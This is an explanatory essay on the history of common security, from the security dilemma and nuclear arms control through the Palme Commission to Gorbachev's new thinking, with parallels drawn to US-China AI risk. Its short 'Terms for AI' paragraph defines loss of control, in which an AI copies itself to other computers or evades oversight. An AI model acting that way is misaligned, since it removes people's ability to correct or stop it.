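# Common Security: From the Palme Commission to Proposals for Advanced AI

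## Nuclear deterrence and the security dilemma before 1980

Common security is the view that a state cannot be secure against a rival unless the rival is secure too, so the two must build their security together. The term entered political debate in 1982, when an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made it the title of a report on disarmament. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a conference volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that a government decides on its own forces, but its safety also depends on how its adversaries respond, so no country can make itself safe in the long run by acting alone. This argument is based on the rivals' interests and does not require them to be friends.

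Since 2023, scientists, diplomats and company executives have made similar arguments about advanced AI. The United States and China lead the field, and each fears that slowing down would give the other the advantage. Yet an AI system that escaped human control, or that helped someone build a biological weapon, could threaten both countries regardless of which one built it. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, argued that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, mentions neither Palme nor common security, and many other AI proposals also use the reasoning without naming it.

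By September 2026, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In June, however, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had found little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two powers. Lonergan (2026) took up the subject in November in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, whose title uses a phrase with a Cold War history, "build confidence". Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union learned to live with each other's nuclear weapons.

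### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the absence of any authority above groups that live side by side. Each group fears attack and acquires power, which makes the others less secure. They prepare for the worst, which gives the first group another reason to arm. This can happen even if no group wants war. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff as the extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

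The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he argued in a 1951 book that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion that drives the process. If he was right, states have no way to achieve common security.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When defence is easier and clearly distinguishable from offence, as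 with fixed fortifications, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. When attack is easier and all weapons look alike, even a peaceful state buys the arms an aggressor would buy and has reason to strike first. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this worst case, largely because governments believed that attack had the advantage, a belief that trench warfare later disproved.

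One Cold War example is the Tallinn system, the American name for a defensive installation that the Soviet Union was building in the 1960s. American analysts could not at first tell what it was for. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the American military chiefs cited the ambiguous intelligence as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to fully develop Nike-X, an American missile defence system. Better information later showed that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to the American ability to retaliate.

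Jervis warned that knowing about the security dilemma brings its own danger. British leaders in the 1930s believed that needless suspicion had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but Germany was not, and the policy helped to destroy Europe. A government often cannot be sure whether a rival is frightened, in which case reassurance works, or ambitious, in which case it may do harm.

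### A two-state example

In a small numerical example, two states, A and B, must each choose whether to arm or restrain themselves without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's results, and higher numbers are better. B's results mirror A's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| A arms alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
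| A restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is always better for A. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both arm and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff for arming alone, which is now 2, perhaps because the extra weapons cost a great deal and bring no political gain. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, and joint restraint is stable. Joint arming is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to arm gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraint. Which outcome results depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint gives A an average of 3*p*, while arming gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better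 choice once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming gives an average of 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than restraint whatever the value of *p*.

Jervis illustrated the assurance game with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others runs after a rabbit. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited does most to drive the security dilemma. For example, if a state that restrained itself alone got 0.5 instead of 0, because it could survive being cheated, it would need to see only a one-third chance of its rival's restraint for restraint to be the better choice. Inspection helps by raising a state's estimate of that chance. States can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no fixed end, since each can respond to cheating in the next round. Splitting one large bargain into many small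 ones has a similar effect, because a single betrayal then does little harm.

Writers on AI do not always separate the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each accelerates for fear of falling victim to the other. That fear is present in both games, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that each country would rather race alone than share restraint. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, which fits the assurance game better. The game that real rivals are playing depends on their payoffs. These are matters of judgement, and a danger that falls on both sides can change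 them.

Governments may also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It left out the case in which neither built.

### Mutual deterrence

Mutual deterrence keeps the peace through each side's ability to destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967) called this ability assured destruction. He distinguished it from a first-strike capability, the ability to eliminate an opponent's retaliatory forces before they could be used. The United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Its forces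 on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's figures, 400 of these could destroy over one third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

McNamara did not think the Soviet Union was seriously seeking a first-strike capability, but he held that its intentions hardly mattered, since the United States would keep its power to retaliate regardless. Security, he said, meant planning for the worst plausible case. When both sides plan this way, each responds to what the other could do, which McNamara called a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He argued that a heavy American system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, would push the Soviet Union to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out. He had made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier,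 Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

His puzzlement is understandable, because deterrence reverses the usual meaning of defence. Jervis explained that when neither side can protect its people, missiles aimed at cities serve a defensive purpose, since their owner can credibly threaten to use them only in retaliation. A shield over those cities helps an attacker, who could strike first and hope to survive the reply. The same logic led some American analysts of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because Soviet leaders who were confident they could retaliate would have less reason to fire first in a crisis. Some strategists thus held, two decades before Palme, that making a rival's missiles more secure could improve one's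 own security.

In Jervis's analysis, secure retaliatory forces had much the same effect as strong fortifications. Two rival countries could both have them, they were fairly cheap, and neither country had to match every increase by the other. But security now depended on each side's belief that the other would risk total destruction to defend its vital interests, and a government might buy weapons it did not need in order to look resolute. Some American officials believed that a nuclear war could stay limited. If they were right, the size and accuracy of each arsenal mattered again, and much of the stability disappeared.

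### Arms control, verification and confidence-building

Arms control limits weapons or their use by agreement, while disarmament removes the weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a leading arms control agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept them from merging into a regional shield, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

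In effect, the two governments agreed to leave most of their citizens exposed to each other's missiles. The treaty did not limit those missiles, but it committed both sides to keep negotiating about them. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Under the ABM Treaty, each country used its own "national technical means", such as reconnaissance satellites, so no inspector had to enter the other country. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything from them, and a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, considered doubtful cases. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such methods. This approach suited weapons that were large, fixed and slow to build,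 because a satellite could find a new launch site long before it was ready. Jervis valued inspection for that kind of warning. Even a perfect system could not show what a government would want in ten years, but it could relieve present fears and leave time to respond.

A confidence-building measure reduces the fear of surprise attack without limiting any weapon. The European states, the United States and Canada adopted several in *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), after two years of talks in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Governments worried that a large exercise could hide preparations for an attack. According to the OSCE, the conference's successor, the signatories therefore agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops at least 21 days ahead, and they could invite foreign observers. An American briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Library called the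 measures modest but significant and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them.

The commitment was voluntary, and for a state whose territory extended beyond Europe, it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European frontiers, which left out most of the Soviet Union. Still, in January 1976 the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament that NATO members had already given notice of seven exercises (Hansard, 1976).

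### The setting in 1980

These agreements were part of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs in the 1970s. Jervis attributed détente partly to a change in American thinking. Most American decision-makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36 per cent of military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives mainly defensive.

West Germany had pursued its own version of détente since 1969, called Ostpolitik, or "eastern policy". Chancellor Willy Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr, later a member of Palme's commission, dealt directly with communist governments in the hope of easing the division of Germany. They signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 and with East Germany in 1972. The Helsinki Final Act extended this approach to the whole continent. It affirmed existing borders, as Moscow wanted, and included human rights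 commitments that Western governments valued.

By 1980 détente was failing. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Moscow presented it as a replacement for older missiles, but NATO governments saw it as a new threat. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and also offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that he and Brezhnev had signed the previous summer.

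### Terms for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, for instance because it copies itself to other computers or evades oversight. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model, often written as FLOP.

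## The Palme Commission and its 1982 report

The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues first met in Vienna in September 1980, nine months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Its chairman, Olof Palme, had been prime minister of Sweden until 1976 and now led the opposition. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), he recalled that the superpowers were then exchanging little except accusations, and that members heard at the first meeting that saving the SALT II treaty was the most urgent problem. He modeled the commission on one led by Willy Brandt, which had just reported on rich and poor countries. Palme and two other members of the new commission had served on Brandt's.

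### Members and meetings

The commission's own membership list, reprinted in the United Nations' *Sécurité collective* (1983), a French translation of the report, has 17 names, including Palme's. The French politician Jean-Marie Daillet stopped taking part in January 1982, leaving 16 members when the commission adopted its report in Stockholm on 25 April. The Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022) gives the number as 14 and describes Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway as the only woman. The commission's own list is the better authority on the number, and the description of Brundtland is wrong because the Indian ambassador C. B. Muthamma was also a woman.

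Five members had been heads of state or government: Palme, Brundtland, Józef Cyrankiewicz of Poland, Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria and Joop den Uyl of the Netherlands. Cyrus Vance had resigned as American secretary of state in April 1980, and David Owen had been British foreign secretary until 1979. Egon Bahr, the architect of Ostpolitik, chaired the West German parliament's subcommittee on disarmament. Georgi Arbatov directed the Soviet institute that studied the United States and Canada, and later helped bring the commission's ideas to Moscow. Other members came from Canada, Guyana, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Tanzania, but none came from China, which had nuclear weapons.

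Palme stressed that everyone on the commission served in a personal capacity. This was more plausible for Vance, who was out of office, than for Arbatov, a full member of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The mix of members was still unusual. Lord Mayhew told the House of Lords that people of real standing on both sides of the Iron Curtain had signed the report (Hansard, 1982).

The commission met twelve times in about twenty months. In Moscow in June 1981, Palme met Leonid Brezhnev, and the members discussed disarmament with a Soviet deputy foreign minister and a deputy chief of the general staff. They ended that meeting by appealing to both superpowers to preserve the ABM Treaty. In December several members went on from Tokyo to Hiroshima, where survivors of the two atomic bombings described what they had seen. In February 1982, Eugene Rostow, head of the American arms control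 agency, explained his government's position at a meeting near New York. The secretariat in Vienna was small, so the commission asked outside specialists for papers. Barry Blechman of the United States, Johan Jørgen Holst of Norway and Emma Rothschild of Britain drafted the final report.

The phrase "common security" probably came from Bahr. He submitted a paper to the commission under that title, and no other paper on its list uses those words in its title. *Kommission Common Security 2022 gegründet*, a notice from the German peace initiative Neue Entspannungspolitik, also traces the concept to Palme's commission working closely with Bahr. The idea fits his earlier work on Ostpolitik, though others may have used the phrase before him. In September 1983, he was one of several speakers on the meaning of the concept at a SIPRI conference.

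The report appeared in 1982 as *Common Security: A Programme for Disarmament*. The American edition, *Common Security: A Blueprint for Survival* (Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, 1982), had a prologue by Vance.

### The argument

The commission did not set out its case as a formal proof, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Nobody can win a nuclear war.** The damage would make the word "victory" meaningless, and neither side could count on keeping the war small. To believe in a limited nuclear war, the commission wrote, one must make "incredible assumptions about the rationality of decision makers under intense pressure". One must also assume that communications, military discipline and government itself would go on working amid the destruction.

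2. **No state can protect itself alone.** There was no effective defence against nuclear missiles, and the commission did not expect one in the foreseeable future. A country that added warheads to its arsenal remained exactly as exposed as before.

3. **A rival's fear is a danger to oneself.** New weapons may do worse than provoke a rival to arm in reply. A frightened government may decide that war is inevitable and that its own position will only deteriorate, and so attack first.

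4. **Restraint must therefore be mutual.** If neither side can gain safety by frightening the other, each has an interest in the other's security, and the two can only obtain it by cooperating.

Robert McNamara could have accepted the first two premises in 1967, and the third is the security dilemma that Herz and Jervis had described. A supporter of mutual deterrence could grant all three and conclude only that each side should keep a secure retaliatory force and avoid provoking the other. The commission's case for going beyond deterrence depends largely on a fourth claim, that deterrence would not hold indefinitely, which is the hardest of the four to test. The commission pointed to technical accidents, human error and local wars that might draw in the great powers. It also thought the danger was growing, because more accurate missiles and doctrines of limited nuclear war made both arsenals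 look built for fighting.

The argument also depends on what each side wants. In its discussion of verification, the commission reasoned that if an agreement reflects mutual interests, a party that breaks it acts against its own interests. That is true in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The commission did not use game theory, but it gave two reasons to think the superpowers were in an assurance game. Military superiority was of no use if nuclear war could not be won, and it was ruinously expensive. The world's governments were spending about $650 billion a year on their armed forces, more than a twentieth of all national income. Soviet and American leaders, however, may not have seen their interests this way.

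### Six principles

The commission drew six principles from its argument. The first was that all nations have a legitimate right to security, whatever their ideology. The second was that military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations. States kept the right under the United Nations Charter to defend themselves and to help the victim of an attack, but the commission wanted self-defence defined more narrowly because governments invoked it too readily.

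The third principle was restraint in national policy, and the fourth was that military superiority cannot bring security. The commission proposed parity instead, meaning a rough balance of forces. Parity did not require identical arsenals, since countries differed in geography and military tradition, and the commission conceded that it was partly a matter of perception. Palme concluded that only the parties themselves could define parity, so accepting it committed a government to negotiate.

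Under the fifth principle, common security required limits on the quality of weapons as well as cuts in their number, because a smaller force of more accurate missiles could be more frightening than the force it replaced. The commission wanted negotiators to begin with the weapons that most alarmed the other side.

In its sixth principle, the commission opposed "linkage", the practice of making arms talks depend on a rival's conduct elsewhere. Jimmy Carter's decision to delay the SALT II vote after the invasion of Afghanistan was a recent example. The commission argued that arms talks were not a reward for good behaviour, and that governments needed them most when relations were bad. It accepted that arms control could not advance very far without a wider political settlement, and that events would tend to link the two, but held that governments should not link them deliberately.

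### The recommendations

The final goal was general and complete disarmament, but the commission spent most of its effort on steps that governments could negotiate soon. It gave some of them two years and others five. Palme told the General Assembly that none of the measures required a government to give up its basic convictions, although together they would transform the situation. The main proposals on weapons were these:

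| Subject | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear forces | Settle any changes to SALT II and keep the ABM Treaty | Make large further cuts and limit new types |
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | Agree on parity at a level low enough for NATO to forgo its new missiles | Begin talks on the nuclear weapons remaining in Europe |
| Battlefield nuclear weapons | Begin talks on a zone without them | Establish the zone, starting in Central Europe |
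| Troops in Central Europe | Conclude a first agreement on reductions | Set equal ceilings at lower levels |
| Chemical weapons | Agree on a European zone without them | Ban production and destroy stocks worldwide |
| Nuclear tests | Agree on a complete ban | |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Ban tests and begin talks on deployment | Ban deployment |

The commission expected progress on nuclear weapons in Europe to depend on the result of negotiations over troops. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had been negotiating in Vienna since 1973 over their forces in Central Europe. They had agreed in principle on a ceiling of 900,000 men for each side, including no more than 700,000 in ground forces, but they still disagreed about how many men were already there. The commission asked the foreign ministers to meet and finish the negotiations before the end of 1982.

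The commission recommended that regions outside Europe hold conferences on security and cooperation modelled on the one at Helsinki. It also argued that armies competed with development for money and skilled people. It estimated that a 10 per cent cut in the nuclear powers' arms spending would free more than enough money to double financial aid to the 31 least developed countries.

Some members added reservations. Vance, Owen and Robert Ford of Canada did not share the commission's particular alarm about the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. They doubted that possessing it would make a leader readier to start a nuclear war, though they were not calling for its deployment. Den Uyl thought an overall nuclear balance was possible without strict equality in every category.

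### The battlefield zone

The most disputed recommendation concerned nuclear weapons meant for use against troops at the front. These were mainly artillery shells, mines and rockets with a range of up to about 150 kilometres. NATO and the Warsaw Pact both kept large numbers of them near the border between the blocs. In a war, advancing troops could quickly overrun them, so local commanders would press for permission to fire the weapons before losing them. A decision that might destroy Europe could then come in the first days, or even hours, of fighting.

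The commission proposed a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons, starting in Central Europe and later extending from the northern to the southern flank of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. It left the boundaries to negotiation but suggested a width of 150 kilometres on each side. Both alliances would remove all nuclear munitions and their storage sites from the zone. They would also stop rehearsing nuclear operations there and stop preparing to lay nuclear mines. Most of the guns and launchers could also fire conventional ammunition, so the agreement would regulate them rather than ban them. Each side could demand a limited number of on-site inspections. The zone was to be part of an agreement to reduce conventional forces to equal levels.

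Arbatov objected inside the commission, and his dissent appears as a footnote in the United Nations edition. He pointed out that either side could bring the munitions back quickly. He argued that an agreement of such small military value would be hard to negotiate and might create a false sense of safety. He preferred deep cuts in all tactical and medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe, or a complete ban on them.

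Bahr also wanted to go further, but in a different way. In a comment annexed to the report, he proposed removing all nuclear weapons from European states that had none of their own, including both Germanys. Under his plan, NATO and the Warsaw Pact would establish a rough balance of conventional forces, and both alliances would continue unchanged. Some members supported him. Blechman later remembered the question of a nuclear-free zone as a particular source of tension within the commission.

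The British government rejected the proposed zone. Lord Belstead, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 1982 that a state with bad intentions could station its weapons just outside the zone and aim them at targets inside. Lord Kennet complained that the minister had confused a zone without battlefield nuclear weapons with one free of all nuclear weapons. Belstead thought the difficulty applied to both. He was right about range, but the commission had already accepted that aircraft and longer-range missiles could strike the area. The zone was meant to remove the weapons that commanders would be under most pressure to use early, and Belstead's objection did not address that purpose.

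Palme told people who considered the zone militarily unimportant that, in that case, they risked little by agreeing to it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a measure with little military effect may not be worth years of negotiation. His better argument was that the zone would build confidence. Troops might bring the warheads back, but he said nobody moved nuclear weapons around like sacks of potatoes, and inspectors would have a chance to notice. The time gained would be useful in a crisis even if the weapons eventually returned.

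Palme became prime minister again in October 1982, and his government soon asked the members of both alliances to consider the idea. Moscow replied in January 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear-free zone outlined for Europe by Soviets*. It accepted the principle but wanted a zone 500 or 600 kilometres wide, which would have taken in nearly all of East and West Germany. A symmetrical zone of that size would have affected NATO more, because the Warsaw Pact had far more territory behind its front line. NATO would have lost most of the ground on which it could keep such weapons in Central Europe.

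### Related ideas

Common security is easily confused with collective security. In a collective security system, members renounce force against one another and promise to act together against any member that attacks. The United Nations Charter rests on this idea. Common security requires no such promise between rivals. GDRC's *Promoting Security*, which reproduces a chapter by the later Commission on Global Governance, treats the two as separate concepts. However, United Nations translators rendered "common security" in most places as *sécurité collective*, even in the title.

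The commission also recommended collective security for border disputes in the Third World, which added to the risk of confusion. The five permanent members of the Security Council would agree in advance to support United Nations action in such disputes, or at least not to veto it. The United Nations could then send fact-finders, observers and eventually troops, if possible before any fighting began. The commission left NATO and the Warsaw Pact out of the scheme because their rivalry would have blocked it. Belstead said that the scheme still would not work, because the Falklands and Afghanistan showed that the United Nations would rarely have enough warning.

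The commission proposed negotiated limits that bound both alliances and did not call for either side to disarm alone. It doubted that any country would limit its arms for long while its rivals did not. Palme thanked the peace movements for reviving public debate but told the General Assembly that he did not agree with all their slogans. The British government saw the exclusion of unilateral disarmament as one of the report's chief merits.

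The commission wrote that common security "must replace the present expedient of deterrence through armaments", but it expected the elimination of nuclear weapons to be gradual. In the meantime, it wanted each nuclear state to reduce its arsenal to a small, secure retaliatory force. It also called the ABM Treaty indispensable, although the treaty kept both populations exposed to attack. It denied that this meant approving of peace by threat, arguing that the treaty merely reflected the fact that no defence worked. In practice, its programme would have left mutual deterrence in place for years, at lower levels of arms and tension. The arms controllers of the 1960s had wanted much the same, but the commission refused to accept it as the final goal.

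### Objections in the 1980s

Blechman recalled in the Olof Palme International Center's volume that American arms control organisations welcomed the report, but the press and the political establishment took much less interest. Ronald Reagan's administration was then expanding American forces. The British government was more polite and called the report a valuable contribution. One group of papers at the SIPRI conference dealt entirely with deterrence and its alternatives. Its contributors included Rothschild and the American strategist Thomas Schelling, and one paper was titled "The death of deterrence".

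NATO governments still credited deterrence with having kept the peace in Europe since 1945. The commission acknowledged that war in Europe seemed less imminent than it had twenty years earlier. Palme counted 130 to 140 local wars since 1945, almost all in the Third World, and a defender of deterrence could have cited the same figures to argue that it worked where it applied. Palme answered that nobody could make deterrence foolproof.

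The absence of nuclear war up to 1982 could not settle whether deterrence was safe in the long run. Suppose that deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year. The chance of no failure in the 33 years from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to 1982 would then be about 72 per cent (0.99 to the power of 33), but the chance of at least one failure over a century would be about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the true risk may have been much lower. Critics could also reply that a Europe with fewer nuclear weapons might see more conventional wars. The commission answered that a conventional war there would itself be a catastrophe and would almost certainly turn nuclear.

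Lord Leatherland suggested to the government in the Lords that if all nuclear weapons disappeared, the Russians would have vast superiority in conventional troops, and Belstead agreed. Palme felt that this criticism overlooked what the commission had written. He acknowledged that NATO had brought nuclear weapons into Europe to make up for what it saw as its weakness in conventional forces, and the report therefore made rough conventional parity a precondition for removing them. This met the objection in principle, but in practice the Vienna talks had gone on for nine years without agreement on how many troops to cut, so waiting for them might delay the removal of nuclear weapons indefinitely.

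The commission and the British government disagreed less than it seemed. When Lord Mackie suggested that any agreement would require the Soviet Union to have some sense of security, Belstead replied that balanced reductions would provide it, "not only for the Western powers but for the Soviet Union as well". Belstead had rejected the commission's best-known proposal, but here he repeated its central idea. The commission and the government differed over who should move first. A few minutes earlier, Lord Nugent had cited the new Soviet leader's boast of invincible might and asked that Moscow act before others committed themselves, and Belstead had entirely agreed.

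Soviet secrecy gave Western critics a further reason for caution. Journalists and opposition politicians could expose a democracy that broke an agreement, while the Soviet government faced no such scrutiny at home. The commission saw the problem, and noted that negotiators sometimes told their adversaries things they kept from their own citizens. Satellites had made it much easier to count weapons, but serious doubts about intentions remained. Mobile launchers, and weapons that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, were especially hard to check.

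The commission called for adequate rather than perfect verification, since insisting on perfection would prevent any agreement. Treaties that made deeper cuts should have more detailed checks. Governments should provide the data that negotiators needed and never deliberately hide weapons covered by an agreement. National satellites would be enough to verify some treaties, while others would need automatic sensors on the parties' territory or visits by inspectors. The commission thought that any such intrusion should be as limited as possible, but it refused to rule out inspection on principle. Arbatov endorsed this position with the other members, although his endorsement did not bind his government.

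The two sides were still unequal in this respect. The commission's list of working papers names the Western specialists who wrote for it, but attributes six papers only to a "Soviet expert".

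## Soviet new thinking and the arms treaties of 1985 to 1991

Leonid Brezhnev still led the Soviet Union when the commission finished its report, and its ideas had almost no effect on his policy. Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985, and within a year he told a party congress that Soviet and American security could only be mutual. That claim became the core of new thinking, the Soviet foreign policy doctrine of the late 1980s.

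### Routes to Moscow

Georgi Arbatov was the most direct link between the Palme Commission and Soviet new thinking. According to Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Arbatov counted Egon Bahr as a friend and credited the commission with introducing common security to Soviet officials. He belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of foreign policy advisers in the early years. Researchers at his institute and others used the international standing of the commission's report to press their case with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The report's Moscow edition also gave Soviet readers Western estimates of the conventional forces in Europe when their own government published no such figures.

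Social democratic parties provided a second route. Gorbachev sought out Willy Brandt, president of the Socialist International, the worldwide association of these parties. He told Brandt that new thinking drew on Lenin, on "our socialist friends" and on the reports of several international commissions, including Palme's. Bahr's party, the West German SPD, was in opposition from 1982 but negotiated directly with East Germany's ruling party. In 1985 the two parties published a plan for a zone free of chemical weapons. In 1986 they proposed a corridor without battlefield nuclear weapons, extending 150 kilometres on each side of the border, as the Palme Commission had suggested. Neither plan bound the West German government, which did not adopt them.

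Scientists and doctors formed a third channel. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* follows two of their networks, the Pugwash movement of scientists and the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, into Soviet policy debates. Some exchanges were less formal. In January 1987 a Soviet embassy attaché invited Lutz Unterseher, a defence researcher in Bonn, to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers on how to restructure armies for defence. Unterseher correctly guessed that the man worked for the KGB, but handed over the papers because he had written them entirely from open sources. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, Knight (2026) thinks the request came from Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of Arbatov's institute, a Foreign Ministry planner, or both. Knight, a friend and former collaborator of Unterseher, found no document that settles the question. Evangelista interviewed Kokoshin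 in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him.

Gorbachev's contact with Western social democrats is easier to document than their influence on him. He wanted their support and had reason to flatter them. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev played down the role of the Soviet institutes, and Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, agrees that they gave Gorbachev no finished doctrine in 1985. Gorbachev worked out his ideas in office, while he faced a stagnant economy, a fruitless war in Afghanistan and an arms race with a richer rival. Holloway also points out that the idea of mutual security was already widespread, so Gorbachev could have encountered it in many places besides the Palme report. Historians still dispute how much the report influenced him.

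### The congress speech of February 1986

Gorbachev set out his position on 25 February 1986, three days before an assassin killed Palme in Stockholm. His reasoning in the Russian text from the Gorbachev Foundation (1986) is close to the commission's. He argued that modern weapons left no state any hope of protecting itself by military and technical means alone, even with the strongest defences, and that security could not rest forever on fear of retaliation. Everyone had to feel equally safe, because fear made governments unpredictable. Gorbachev came close to admitting the security dilemma when he promised that the Soviet Union would give nobody grounds, "even imaginary" ones, to fear for their security.

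Dahlgren adds in *Egon Bahr und die Idee der Gemeinsamen Sicherheit* that Gorbachev, speaking about Palme after the murder, referred explicitly to the thinking of Palme and Bahr. Dahlgren was Palme's foreign policy adviser and is a sympathetic source, but Gorbachev's remark to Brandt supports his account.

Much of the speech was conventional Soviet politics. Gorbachev called the United States the engine of militarism and blamed imperialism for the war in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting for six years. His argument against relying on defences also served a Soviet interest. In 1983 Ronald Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space. The Soviet Union could have matched it only at great cost. An American official could reasonably have suspected that "mutual security" was a new argument for stopping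 SDI, and only Soviet concessions would ease that suspicion.

The Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Gorbachev Talk to 27th Congress* reported that Gorbachev named two subjects on which a summit might succeed: an end to nuclear tests, and the removal of American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He was ready to settle the missile question separately from long-range weapons and SDI. He also said that disarmament was impossible without verification, though the Soviet government had long treated foreign inspectors as spies.

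The Soviet offer on nuclear tests failed. The commission had wanted a complete ban within two years, and Moscow had stopped testing in August 1985. The Reagan administration objected, among other things, that nobody could verify a ban. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences then set up seismic stations near the main test sites in both countries to show that verification was possible. Risse writes that the House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium in 1986, but the administration and its allies in Congress defeated the measure. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

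### Reasonable sufficiency

In the same speech Gorbachev called for limiting armed forces to "reasonable sufficiency". The phrase came to mean forces large enough to defend a country but not to attack another. This idea applied Jervis's distinction between offence and defence to a whole army. Tank divisions, bridging units and assault troops let an army seize ground, while minefields, anti-tank weapons and dispersed artillery mainly help to hold it.

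Gorbachev first used the phrase "reasonable sufficiency" loosely. He said the limit on Soviet forces still depended on the actions of the United States and its allies, which a general could read as permission to match NATO weapon for weapon. The Soviet military argued that its doctrine was already defensive in its aims, so its forces need not change. Kokoshin and other civilian researchers replied that defensive aims were not enough, and that Soviet forces should be unable to carry out a large offensive or even a large counter-offensive.

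The dispute mattered because Soviet war plans had relied on a rapid advance into Western Europe. Kokoshin worked with General Valentin Larionov to revive the writings of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet officer who had argued for strategic defence in the 1920s. Knight considers this shrewd politics, since a Russian precedent was easier for Soviet officers to accept than a German one. By about 1990 the civilians had largely won on paper. A draft doctrine from the Defence Ministry defined sufficiency as the inability to conduct "large-scale offensive operations".

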